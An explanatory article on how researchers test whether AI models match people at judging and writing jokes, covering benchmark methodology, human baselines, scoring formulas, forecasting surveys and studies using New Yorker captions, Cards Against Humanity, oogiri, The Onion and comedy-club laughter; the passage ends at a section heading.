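# When machines will match human abilities such as humour, sarcasm, troubleshooting and lie detection

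## What it means for a machine to match a human ability

People often bring up humour, sarcasm, troubleshooting and lie detection when they ask how close artificial intelligence (AI) has come to human intelligence. Large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, will at least attempt all four. Researchers check whether the models already match people by giving both the same tests, while the evidence about when they will match people in the future consists of forecasts. In both cases, the answer depends heavily on what "match" means.

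Turing (1950) discussed objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be having a sense of humour, using words properly, learning from experience or enjoying strawberries and cream. He observed that people usually offer no support for these claims, and suspected that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, each ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. It is also a mistake to generalise from one success, such as a chatbot's good joke. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) describes a debate split between enthusiasm based on a few isolated examples and scepticism based on isolated failures.

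These four abilities are tempting markers because each seems to require something that machines lack. A joke depends on what its audience already knows and expects. People who are being sarcastic or lying say something other than what they think, so detecting either seems to require theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, desires and intentions. Troubleshooting seems to require hands-on experience, such as knowing how a particular pump sounds when a bearing is failing.

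A test score shows whether a machine's answers were right, but not how it reached them. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on how to define tests of AI progress, describes a cycle that results from this. Someone proposes a test that apparently only an intelligent being could pass, someone else writes a program that passes it, and people who can see how the program works then decide that the test never required intelligence. Agreeing on the terms of the comparison before the result is known offers some protection against this.

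### Four choices behind a claim of parity

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reaches on the same test as the machine, under stated conditions. Parity is a machine score equal to a named human baseline. Anyone who claims parity has to specify which people, which part of the ability, which conditions, and who decides what counts as a right answer.

Whether a machine matches a human ability can depend on which people it is compared with. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose grading AI systems by percentile among skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th, and an "exceptional" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell,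 Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would use a broader group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, and report what percentage of that sample the system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard.

For troubleshooting, comparing a machine with most people and comparing it with experts could give opposite answers. Most people who finished secondary school have never worked in a research laboratory, so a machine could diagnose a failed experiment better than nearly all of them and still be no use to the scientists who run such experiments. For jokes, the important difference is between an ordinary person and a professional comedy writer. For sarcasm, the comparison also depends on language and culture. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*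 recommends that researchers name the population they use as a reference, because psychology has relied too much on educated people in rich, industrialised democracies.

Even after choosing which people to test, researchers have to combine their answers into one score. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how the makers of well-known language tests had done this. In SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language-understanding tasks, several human baselines come from a majority vote among five workers, while another is an average of individual scores. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. A machine that scores 90% would beat each of the five people but fall short of their majority vote.

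Matching a human ability can mean matching only part of it. Understanding a joke is a different task from writing one, and the other three abilities have similar divisions: recognising sarcasm or using it, detecting a lie or telling one, identifying a fault or repairing it. Burnell and colleagues separate such parts in their list of human cognitive abilities. For instance, they place interpreting tone of voice or facial expression under social perception, but count deceiving someone as a social skill. They also divide problem solving into representing the problem, retrieving relevant knowledge, breaking the task into sub-goals, planning and carrying out the plan. A multiple-choice question about a broken machine may test little besides knowledge retrieval.

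Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Tools complicate the comparison because they can change what a test measures. A history quiz measures memory in a person without a phone, but searching skill in a system with internet access. Morris and colleagues point out that the fairest comparison may be with a person who has help. For example, anyone judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough would want to compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology.

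Practice has often fallen short of this. Declerck and colleagues found that on almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, systems answered the full test while people answered a small sample of it, in the worst case about 3% of the items. Bored, badly paid workers are also a poor measure of human ability, and pay for the human test-takers in the benchmarks they studied ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, with no published figure for some tasks.

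Even when people and machines take a test under equal conditions, the results may not show how well a machine would do in ordinary life. Test designers like constrained problems because they are easy to mark, but *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues that the constraints also allow solutions that do not carry over to the real task. A bar exam, for example, is easier to evaluate than legal practice but omits much of it. Similarly, a sarcastic remark on a test sheet comes without the speaker's face or the history between speaker and listener. A system's performance can also depend on its users. Morris and colleagues judged the image generator DALL-E 2 to be an "expert" system that might be only "competent" in practice, because most people found it hard to write instructions that drew out its best work. Burnell and colleagues therefore regard cognitive tests as no substitute for trials of a system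 in the work it is meant to do.

Reporting standards have begun to call for some of this information, without which a claim of parity is hard to assess. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating AI tests, gives a test full marks on human performance only if its makers explain how they measured it, and also calls for them to state whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological risks from AI, calls for the number of participants and any important differences between the tests given to people and to the machine.

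### The same answers, scored two ways

The remaining choice is who decides the right answer. This independently established answer, against which judgements are scored, is called the ground truth. Someone still has to choose a scoring formula, and two common formulas can rank the same test-takers differently.

In a hypothetical test of 100 written comments, 20 are sarcastic and 80 are sincere. A machine flags 24 comments as sarcastic, of which 16 are sarcastic and eight are false alarms. It misses the other four sarcastic comments.

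Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The machine was right about 16 sarcastic comments and 72 sincere ones, so its accuracy is 88%.

The F1 score ignores the sincere comments that the machine correctly left alone. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that are right (16 of 24, or 0.67), with recall, the share of true cases found (16 of 20, or 0.80):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73

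The formula is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a test-taker cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the one obvious case. It runs from 0 to 1. Here are the machine and some equally imaginary rivals on the same comments:

| Test-taker | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Missed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 24 | 16 | 4 | 88% | 0.73 |
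| Average person | 18 | 12 | 8 | 86% | 0.63 |
| Cautious person | 8 | 8 | 12 | 88% | 0.57 |
| Expert | 20 | 18 | 2 | 96% | 0.90 |
| Someone who flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0 |

The machine beats the average person and loses to the expert on both accuracy and F1, so "better than humans" and "worse than humans" would both be defensible headlines. It has exactly the same accuracy as the cautious person but a clearly higher F1, because the cautious person misses most of the sarcasm despite never raising a false alarm.

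The last row shows why a score needs to be compared with what someone could get without any skill. Chance level is the score that guessing would give, which is 50% when two answers are equally common. Here most comments are sincere, so a person who calls every comment sincere without reading it gets 80%. An accuracy of 88% is less impressive compared with 80% than with 50%. How much less depends on the base rate, which is the share of the cases examined that have the feature being looked for.

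The machine's two-point lead over the average person is also uncertain. On 100 items, an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so another hundred comments could easily reverse the order. Burnell and colleagues list further sources of uncertainty: badly written or repetitive test items, tests that fail to isolate the intended ability, and the randomness of AI systems, which can answer the same question differently from run to run.

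Scores may also reach an accuracy ceiling, a level they stop rising above even as methods improve. One cause is missing information. If the written statements of liars and truth-tellers don't differ, no method can tell them apart. Another cause is a faulty answer key. If the key to the sarcasm test is wrong about four comments, a reader who understood every comment perfectly would score 96%, the same as the expert.

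Answer keys are wrong often enough to matter. Declerck and colleagues reprint a SuperGLUE item whose passage calls shower gel an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash one's hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. In another item, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. People who answer such items correctly lose points. A machine trained on similar items may learn accidental patterns that match the official answers and so score above any careful human reader. A machine score above the human baseline can therefore be a sign of a bad test.

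### Checkable answers and opinions

A technician can check the diagnosis of a fault, for example by replacing the suspect valve and seeing whether the pump runs. Lies can also be checked, though with more effort. An experimenter who has told half the participants to lie knows which half, and an investigator may later find a receipt that shows whether a suspect told the truth. For both faults and lies, the correct answer does not depend on what judges think, so even a whole panel of experts can be wrong.

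Whether a joke is funny, by contrast, is a matter of opinion, and audiences may disagree. Burnell and colleagues see the same difficulty in creative work generally, and doubt that anyone can isolate creativity objectively in an AI system. Researchers often define a creative product as one that is both novel and of high quality, but quality is subjective and varies by field. Judging sarcasm falls between diagnosing a fault and judging a joke. The author of a remark knows how he or she meant it, but a test may take its correct answers from a vote among readers, who may have misunderstood.

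Judges can disagree without being careless. Declerck and colleagues call it a great oversimplification to assume that every item has a single right answer, since people differ in background and many sentences have more than one plausible reading. They would score systems against several groups of judges. They also distinguish test-makers who ask judges for their own views from those who write one view into the guidelines and ask judges to apply it. Strict guidelines for rating jokes would lead judges to agree, but their agreement would mostly reflect the guidelines.

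The meaning of a score changes too. On a test with two equally common, checkable answers, 50% is chance level and a sign of no skill. If an audience repeatedly picks the funnier of two jokes, one by a machine and one by a comedian, then 50% for the machine is parity with that comedian, in front of that audience. (It would also come out at 50% if the audience were picking at random, which is a reason to check that its members can tell good jokes from bad ones.)

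Audiences must not know whether a person or a machine wrote what they are judging. *Toward Better AI Milestones* attributes any interest in a 1984 book by a program called Racter to the fact that a computer had written it. Using a language model as the audience saves money, but its ratings may be unreliable. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* recommends that the judge be at least a different class of model from the one under test, and that researchers check its ratings against human ratings on both easy and hard items.

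### Feasibility, adoption and median years

A machine may be able to do something even if people don't use it for that purpose. If a program spotted lies better than trained interviewers in every test, courts might still refuse its evidence, and voters might not want the police to have it. Morris and colleagues would count such a system as capable because, in their view, legal, ethical and social obstacles are weak evidence of what the technology can do.

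Forecasting surveys have to make the same distinction in their questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and adds "Think feasibility, not adoption". It also tells respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. Performing at a comedy club whose customers want to watch a person would be a similar case.

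Definitions of feasibility vary in strictness. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a 2016 survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, should it choose to. The 2022 paper instead asked when someone would have "achieved and made public" each milestone. The same ability can therefore have an early date under the 2016 definition, a later one under the 2022 definition, and a still later one for ordinary use. Use is also an unreliable sign of ability. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes the displacement of workers as a lagging indicator for many jobs, because regulation and general friction delay it, but predicts that some employers will install AI before it is ready.

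Surveys usually report as their main result a median forecast year, the year by which a forecaster, or the middle of a group, gives the event a 50% chance. They either give respondents a probability, such as 10%, 50% or 90%, and ask how many years until the event is that likely, or give a number of years and ask for the probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* combines the group's answers into one aggregate distribution and takes the year at which it reaches 50%.

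A median of 2035 does not mean that the forecaster expects the event in 2035. It means that the forecaster thinks it as likely to come after that year, or never, as to come by then. Two forecasters can share that median and believe very different things:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2033 | 2035 | 2038 |
| B | 2028 | 2035 | 2090 |

Forecaster A has a fairly definite date in mind, while Forecaster B is mostly unsure and would be much less surprised than A by a breakthrough in 2028 or by decades without one. A group's middle answer hides differences in the same way. If five people name 2028, 2030, 2035, 2060 and 2100 as the year by which they think the odds are even, the middle answer is 2035, and it would still be 2035 if the person who said 2100 had said "never".

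Some questions also include a condition. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces a question from an earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom that asks for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Someone who thought such a catastrophe likely could give an early year in answer and still doubt that the machine would ever exist.

One missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster, because even someone who judges the odds well should see about half of all milestones reached after the median year they predict. Judging a forecaster takes many separate predictions, each worded clearly enough that people can later agree on whether it came true.

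## Judging which jokes are funny

Much of the research on whether machines can tell a good joke from a bad one uses *The New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest. The magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in suggestions. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 6,000 entries a week. People then rate the captions online as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", which gives researchers thousands of jokes about the same drawing and an audience's ranking of them.

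In 2022 Hessel and colleagues turned the contest into a benchmark with three tasks. In the matching task, a model picks which of five captions belongs to a cartoon, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the ranking task, it picks the funnier of two captions for the same cartoon, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the third task, it explains why a caption is funny. Hessel and colleagues found that models did much worse than people. Two years later, versions of GPT-4 still chose the more popular caption only about 67% of the time, even when the two captions were very far apart in the voting.

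In the matching task, only one of the five captions goes with the cartoon, so the right answer does not depend on taste. In the ranking task, a vote determines which captions count as funnier.

### Training a model on the crowd's votes

Zhou and colleagues investigated why models ranked captions so badly. For 379 contests, they paired captions from the crowd's top ten with captions ranked 1,000–1,009. For a harder test, they paired captions ranked 30–39 with captions ranked 300–309.

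One possible reason was that the models misread the drawings. They worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, and the descriptions written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, contained errors in 89 of the 379 cases. In one, GPT-4o described a snake with an animal's tail hanging out of its mouth as a turtle sticking out its tongue. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%.

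The models may have understood most of the jokes. A humour expert judged that more than 85% of the explanations by o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, captured what was funny. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 76% when it read these explanations before choosing, and fell to 71% when it read its own.

The remaining problem was taste. Zhou and colleagues told the models to imagine being various people who might read the magazine. The most successful character, a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up in New York City with *The New Yorker*, raised GPT-4o's score from 73.5% to 76.5% on 200 pairs, which could easily be luck. Telling GPT-4o to be Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and the contest's creator, made no difference. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task, worked much better. The examples were 5,580 pairs of captions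 from 279 of the cartoons, each with the crowd's preference, and the other 100 cartoons served as the test.

For a human baseline, Zhou and colleagues recruited five experts, including Mankoff and other well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts connected with the contest. In 50 of the test contests, each expert compared the caption that won the vote with the one ranked 1,000th, and the caption ranked 30th with the one ranked 300th.

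| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert | 85.33% | 68% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 84% | 66% |
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| o1 | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 60.7% | 53.2% |
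| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 51.8% | 50.6% |

The fine-tuned model beat the average expert and came slightly below Mankoff, the best of the five. (A caption in the paper describes the model as outperforming the best expert, but the numbers beside it show the opposite.) The margins are small, and with 50 pairs at each level, a single answer moves the experts' majority vote by two points. GPT-4o without fine-tuning also scored much lower in this comparison than the 76.5% it had reached on the 200 pairs. The gains of about three points from better descriptions and explanations therefore deserve little weight, but the gain from fine-tuning is far too big to dismiss on these grounds.

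It is harder to say whether this matches expert ability, because the experts and the model had different tasks. The experts were asked to pick the funniest caption, then scored on how often the crowd agreed with them. The model was trained to reproduce thousands of the same crowd's verdicts. On the easier pairs, two experts agreed with each other about 77% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with the crowd, so their wrong answers may just be differences of opinion.

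Choosing between two captions is also the easiest form of the test. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) includes a version in which models read a written description of a cartoon and pick the funniest caption, and guessing gets only 10% right. GPT-4o did best, with 23%, followed by DeepSeek R1 with 20%, o3-mini with 16% and Gemma 3 27B with 15%. The other eight models scored between 7% and 13.5%, and with 200 questions most of those scores are hard to tell from guessing.

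All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current systems would do. o3-mini, which like o1-preview reasons at length before answering, scored 90% on a task that involved counting objects in a long list, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4o. But it did worse than GPT-4o on captions. Kazemi and colleagues similarly found that extra reasoning helped most on formal problems and least on tasks involving sarcasm and common sense.

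### Teaching a model to find the incongruity

Perhaps the models were reasoning about the wrong things. According to a long-standing theory in psychology, a joke works by breaking an expectation and then making sense of the break in an unexpected way. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model that takes both images and text, to follow those two steps.

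The model was first trained on about 6.3 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of text. Most of it discussed cartoon captions and came from podcast transcripts, commentaries on contest finalists and books on the craft. The rest was general text, included to keep the model from becoming too specialised.

Next, it was trained on 5,163 worked examples written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Each example describes the scene, identifies what is strange about it, works out who is speaking and what is going on, and goes through the captions, in that order. In one, a giant amoeba occupies an airline seat while the man beside it gestures in annoyance. The analysis rejects four unrelated captions and settles on "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." The amoeba is the incongruity, and the joke resolves it by applying the airline's rules for large passengers to a microbe.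 DeepSeek-R1 could be told the right answer in advance and instructed to argue for it, so these examples are partly justifications after the fact. Human annotators then corrected or rejected analyses that automatic checks had flagged.

Finally, the model practised. It produced three answers to each question, and the training made answers that scored above the average of the three more likely in future. The score for an answer was

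R = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × perception + 0.2 × style

Accuracy measured whether the model picked the right caption, and format whether it laid out its reasoning as required. For perception, a second language model checked how many of up to ten important details of the drawing appeared in the reasoning. For style, the second model checked the chosen caption for features such as wordplay and a punchline at the end. The first model got no credit for perception or style if it picked the wrong caption.

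The table compares the largest trained model with people, the same model before training, and three stronger models. The two right-hand columns use pairs like those of Zhou and colleagues.

| Judge | Matching | Ranking | Top 10 against 1,000–1,009 | 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One expert | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 21 graduate students | 53.03% | 65.61% | 54.70% | 52.27% |
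| o3 | 83.33% | 62.85% | 69.05% | 54.57% |
| o4-mini | 75.08% | 62.59% | 60.17% | 51.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1, from text descriptions | 74% | 64.67% | 56.86% | 47.14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B before training | 56% | 55.58% | 53.71% | 50.29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B after training | 69.33% | 76.10% | 62.57% | 50.86% |

Training raised the model's score on the original ranking task by about 20 points, putting it above the students and every other model, but the gains on other tasks were smaller. OpenAI's o3 beat the trained model on matching and on the top-ten pairs without special training, although Vural and colleagues suspect that o3 was trained on more material from *The New Yorker*, whose publisher has a partnership with OpenAI. The trained model did no better than chance on the hardest pairs.

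The practice stage alone raised the smallest model's matching score from 42.67% to 56.67%, while the worked examples alone raised it to 47%. On ranking, no single stage did much, but all three together raised the model's score from 55.06% to 64.42%. These results cast doubt on the claim by Vural and colleagues that most of the improvement came from the worked examples. The researchers also appear to have chosen the weights in the formula by comparing results on the test questions, which tends to inflate the final score.

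The human baselines are weak. The expert, a professional with long experience of the contest, belongs to the research team, and the students came from the same research group and answered 15 questions per task. If the expert also answered 15, scores of 60% and 40% mean nine and six correct answers. Vural and colleagues take these low scores as a sign that experts value originality and craft while crowds want something more accessible. That may be true, but someone guessing at random might also get nine out of 15, and Zhou and colleagues' experts averaged 78% on similar pairs.

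### Whose taste?

*The New Yorker*'s voters are one audience with a particular sense of humour. Models have done worse in tests with other audiences, even though those tests used much newer models than Zhou and colleagues did.

Cards Against Humanity is a deliberately rude party game in which players complete a sentence on a black card with a phrase from a white card. On the publisher's website, a player sees one black card and ten white ones and picks the funniest combination. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. Each model played every round twice, with the white cards in a different order each time.

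The models chose the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time, against a chance level of 10%. A crude rule, which picked whichever white card had won most often in other people's games regardless of the black card, beat them all at 19.11%. A more elaborate statistical model that used the black card reached only 19.77%.

These numbers do not show that the models are worse than people, because nobody knows how well people would have done. Each round records only one player's choice. If a second player would have picked the same card only 18% of the time, the best model already matches an ordinary player and scores have little room to improve. Fettach and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot settle whether the models are worse than people.

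The models agreed with each other more than with the players. Any two of them chose the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds. This was partly due to the order of the cards rather than humour, as DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last. Jokes about bodies and bodily functions made up 31% to 40% of the choices of every model except GPT-5.2, compared with 21% for the players. All five models avoided cards about politics or about identity, such as race and gender, which players chose about twice as often. Fettach and colleagues suspect that training models to be inoffensive has affected their choices. That could explain why the models avoided politics and identity, but not why most of them chose so many jokes about bodies.

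Fettach and colleagues also checked whether the models' judgments matched one group of players more closely than others, dividing players by gender, political views, country and other traits. They found no clear differences, though they had too few players to detect small ones. A Japanese study instead divided people by what they laughed at, and did find such a group.

ZDNet Korea, in an article written with the help of AI tools, describes a study of oogiri, a game in which people compete to give the funniest answer to a prompt. Researchers at the company CyberAgent and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology collected 57,751 votes by 276 people on 14,389 answers. They sorted the voters into seven groups by the answers they had voted for. The groups' tastes were often opposed. Three groups liked self-deprecating jokes, while another disliked them more than anything else. One group liked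 internet slang best, but two others were put off by it.

The researchers then asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose the funniest answers, and worked out how much each model and each group favoured 56 features, such as length, puns and exaggeration. They compared these profiles on a scale where positive numbers mean similar tastes and negative numbers mean opposed ones:

| Model | Agreement with all voters | Agreement with "group 0" |
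|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.22 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.36 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.26 | 0.52 |

Group 0 liked long answers, often in the form of dialogue, and disliked absurd nonsense. The models liked long answers too. Their taste was fairly close to that of some real people, but comparing them only with the overall vote would suggest that they had no feel for oogiri. The table compares kinds of joke, however, so it does not show how often a model and a voter picked the same answer. GPT-5.1 also labelled the joke types, and the researchers found it right in 85.5% of the 110 cases they checked.

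Votes can also be a poor record of what people find funny. On Bokete, a popular oogiri site, people can see how many votes an answer already has before voting. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) warns that this draws still more votes to answers that are already popular. When a model's ranking differs from the vote ranking, this effect may be the reason, rather than a failure to judge what people find funny.

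### Getting the joke or knowing the audience

Someone can pick the winning caption by understanding both jokes and judging which is better, or by knowing what voters tend to like. The crude rule for Cards Against Humanity uses only what players tend to like. It ignores the black card, so its predictions can't depend on understanding the joke, yet it predicts players' choices better than five of the most advanced models of early 2026. A high score for picking winners is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

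For the same reason, a low score is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the jokes. o1-preview could explain most captions well, but its explanations did little to help GPT-4o guess which caption the crowd had preferred. The crowd's own votes helped much more. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a research competition on generating humour, reports a similar pattern with other collections of jokes. Models trained on people's choices between pairs of jokes predicted those choices better than a language model that was asked which joke was better.

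Zhou and colleagues argue that good creative work depends on understanding what other people like, so a machine that cannot work this out is missing part of general intelligence and is not just poorly calibrated. Their view has some merit, since a comedian who understood every joke but could never tell which ones an audience would enjoy would struggle to succeed. But it would be unfair to expect a machine to know a crowd's taste without any experience of that crowd, since people cannot do that either. In Vural and colleagues' study, graduate students did barely better than guessing, scoring 54.7% when choosing between a top-ten caption and one from around 1,000th place.

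Tests that do not involve a vote are better evidence of understanding. On matching, o3 scored 83%, compared with 53% for the students and 100% for the expert. After training only on *New Yorker* cartoons, the smallest of Vural and colleagues' models also improved on two-panel comics of a quite different kind, with its accuracy at choosing a comic's underlying message rising from 43% to 75%. Knowing what *New Yorker* voters like could hardly explain this improvement, although practice at multiple-choice questions about drawings might explain some of it.

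Even then, a model can choose correctly for bad reasons. One cartoon's caption played on the Superman line "it's a bird, it's a plane". A version of Vural and colleagues' model chose that caption, but its explanation relied on a made-up resemblance between the position of a doctor's stethoscope and Superman's flying pose. It did not properly address the catchphrase on which the joke depends.

A harder test of a sense of humour would be whether a model can predict what an unfamiliar audience will laugh at from a description of them. With *The New Yorker*, descriptions of readers barely helped. With oogiri, the results were mixed. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to answer as a 45-year-old woman raised its agreement with group 0 from 0.39 to 0.63, but none of the characters the researchers tried raised GPT-5.1's agreement with the group that most enjoyed self-deprecation above 0.03.

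## Writing jokes that people laugh at

Researchers usually test whether machines can write jokes by giving people and a machine the same prompts, then asking an audience to rate the results without knowing who wrote what. Since 2023, language models have done about as well as members of the public in these blind tests. Very few tests have compared them with professionals, and those were small.

### ChatGPT, the public and *The Onion*

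Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, ran two blind tests of ChatGPT 3.5, then the free version of OpenAI's chatbot. For the first, they paid 123 Americans $2.58 each to write jokes online, and excluded 18 who admitted to copying. The remaining 105 each answered nine prompts, producing 945 jokes. For three prompts, they made up a funny meaning for an acronym, such as "C.O.W.", and for another three they filled in a blank, such as the name of a little-known room in the White House. For the last three they wrote a roast, such as an honest reply to a friend who sings terribly and wants to know how it sounded. ChatGPT wrote 20 answers to each prompt, or 180 in all.

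Another 200 people rated 54 jokes each, half of them by ChatGPT, from 0 for "not funny at all" to 6 for "very funny". ChatGPT's jokes averaged 2.63 and the human writers' jokes 2.20. ChatGPT did better than 73% of the writers on acronyms, 63% on fill-in-the-blank jokes and 87% on roasts. Gorenz and Schwarz had reason to expect ChatGPT to do worse than people on roasts, since OpenAI designed it to avoid offensive language.

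Raters scored ChatGPT's jokes higher on average than jokes by people who were paid a small flat fee to write them. Both averages were below the middle of the scale, so the raters did not find either set very funny.

The second test compared ChatGPT with stronger competitors, the professional writers of the satirical news site *The Onion*. Gorenz and Schwarz gave ChatGPT the latest 50 headlines from the site's local news section and asked for 20 more in the same style. Then 217 students each rated five of ChatGPT's headlines and five of *The Onion*'s. *The Onion*'s headlines averaged 2.49 and ChatGPT's averaged 2.37. About 49% of the students preferred *The Onion*'s headlines overall, 37% preferred ChatGPT's, and the rest had no preference. However, ChatGPT wrote the highest-rated headline, "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly".

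Gorenz and Schwarz concluded that ChatGPT was as funny as the professionals, because the difference in average ratings was not statistically significant. But their figures are compatible with anything from a tiny lead for ChatGPT (0.04 points) to a modest one for *The Onion* (0.28 points). ChatGPT also had help, because the 50 headlines it was given as examples included all 20 that it was competing against.

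### Laughter in a comedy club

People can give a joke a high rating without laughing at it. A test published in 2025 therefore measured laughter at two shows in North Hollywood. It compared jokes by a longtime writer for an American late-night television show with jokes by Witscript, a program that uses one of OpenAI's models to carry out a comedy writer's step-by-step methods.

The writer and Witscript had three days to produce jokes about the same eight news topics, and each side submitted its best joke on each topic. Witscript's creator, a professional comedy writer, ran the test with a colleague and picked Witscript's entries, so those entries reflected an expert's judgement as well as the machine's writing.

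At each show, a comedian told one joke on every topic, four by the writer and four by Witscript. If the first audience heard the writer's joke on a topic, the second heard Witscript's, and vice versa. The comedian did not know which jokes came from the program, and told the audience that a friend had written them. The researchers scored each joke by plotting the loudness of the laughter over time in decibels and calculating the area under the curve, in decibel-seconds.

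| Show | Audience size | Witscript's average | Writer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 106 | 104 |
| Second | 15 | 66 | 99 |

The score mostly reflects how long people laughed, because the typical loudness was the same at both shows. The average laugh lasted about two seconds. Witscript wrote the highest-scoring joke at the first show. It scored 241, which works out to about five seconds of laughter.

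With only four jokes a side at each show, these averages are weak evidence. Scores varied so much from joke to joke that one side would have needed a lead of roughly 100, about the total score of an average joke, to make luck an unlikely explanation. The researchers set a much easier standard, that at least some of Witscript's jokes should get more laughter than some of the writer's. They compared this to the chess computer Deep Blue, which played only six games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Deep Blue won that match. A mediocre comedian would also meet Witscript's standard if their best joke got a bigger laugh than a great comedian's worst.

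The test shows that a professional comedian can get real laughs with machine-written jokes that an expert has selected, but that is some way from showing that a machine writes jokes as well as the late-night writer.

### Higher on average, but fewer of the best

In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, Wu, Weber and Müller (2025) compared captions for well-known meme images written by one group of internet users working alone, another group working with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o by itself. The memes had to be about work, food or sports. Both groups of people had up to five minutes per image to think of captions, and then chose their three favourites.

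Another 98 people rated a sample of 150 memes from each group. On average, they found GPT-4o's memes funnier than those made by people working alone or with GPT-4o's help. The difference came mainly from memes about work, and the differences on food and sports were small enough to be due to chance. People who had GPT-4o's help produced more ideas than people working alone, but their memes were no funnier. Fewer than half of those who had help sent GPT-4o more than one message.

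But people working alone made most of the four funniest memes. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned the kinds of humour that appeal to a wide audience, while people could draw on their own experiences to make something better.

It might seem contradictory for machines to be funnier on average while people make the funniest memes, but both can be true if human memes vary more in quality. Suppose that machine memes have an average rating of 3.2 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5, and human memes have an average of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. These numbers are invented. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the share of memes above each level is:

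| Rating above | Machine memes | Human memes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 66% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 27% | 27% |
| 4.0 | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| 4.6 | 0.3% | 2.3% |

A rating of 4.6 is two standard deviations above the human average, since (4.6 − 3.0) ÷ 0.8 = 2, and 2.8 standard deviations above the machine average. About 23 in a thousand human memes would be rated at least that high, compared with three in a thousand machine memes. But if one human meme and one machine meme were picked at random, the machine meme would be funnier 58% of the time.

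The comparison that matters depends on what the jokes are for. The average matters to a person who wants one quick joke for a birthday card. The best jokes matter more to a comedian, who can write many and perform only those. If the imaginary people and machine each wrote 20 memes and kept the best one, the kept memes would average about 4.5 for the people and 4.1 for the machine.

But machines can also write far more jokes. The best of a thousand machine memes would average about 4.8, higher than the best of 20 human ones. This works only if the machine memes are really different from each other and a person or machine can find the best one.

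The real memes may not follow this pattern. Four memes is a very small sample, and each meme had only about 11 ratings, so a few generous raters could put one in the top four. Even if all three groups were equally good, one of them would take at least three of the top four places about a third of the time. Wu and colleagues' finding about averages is therefore much better supported than their finding about the best memes.

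### One answer against the best of a crowd

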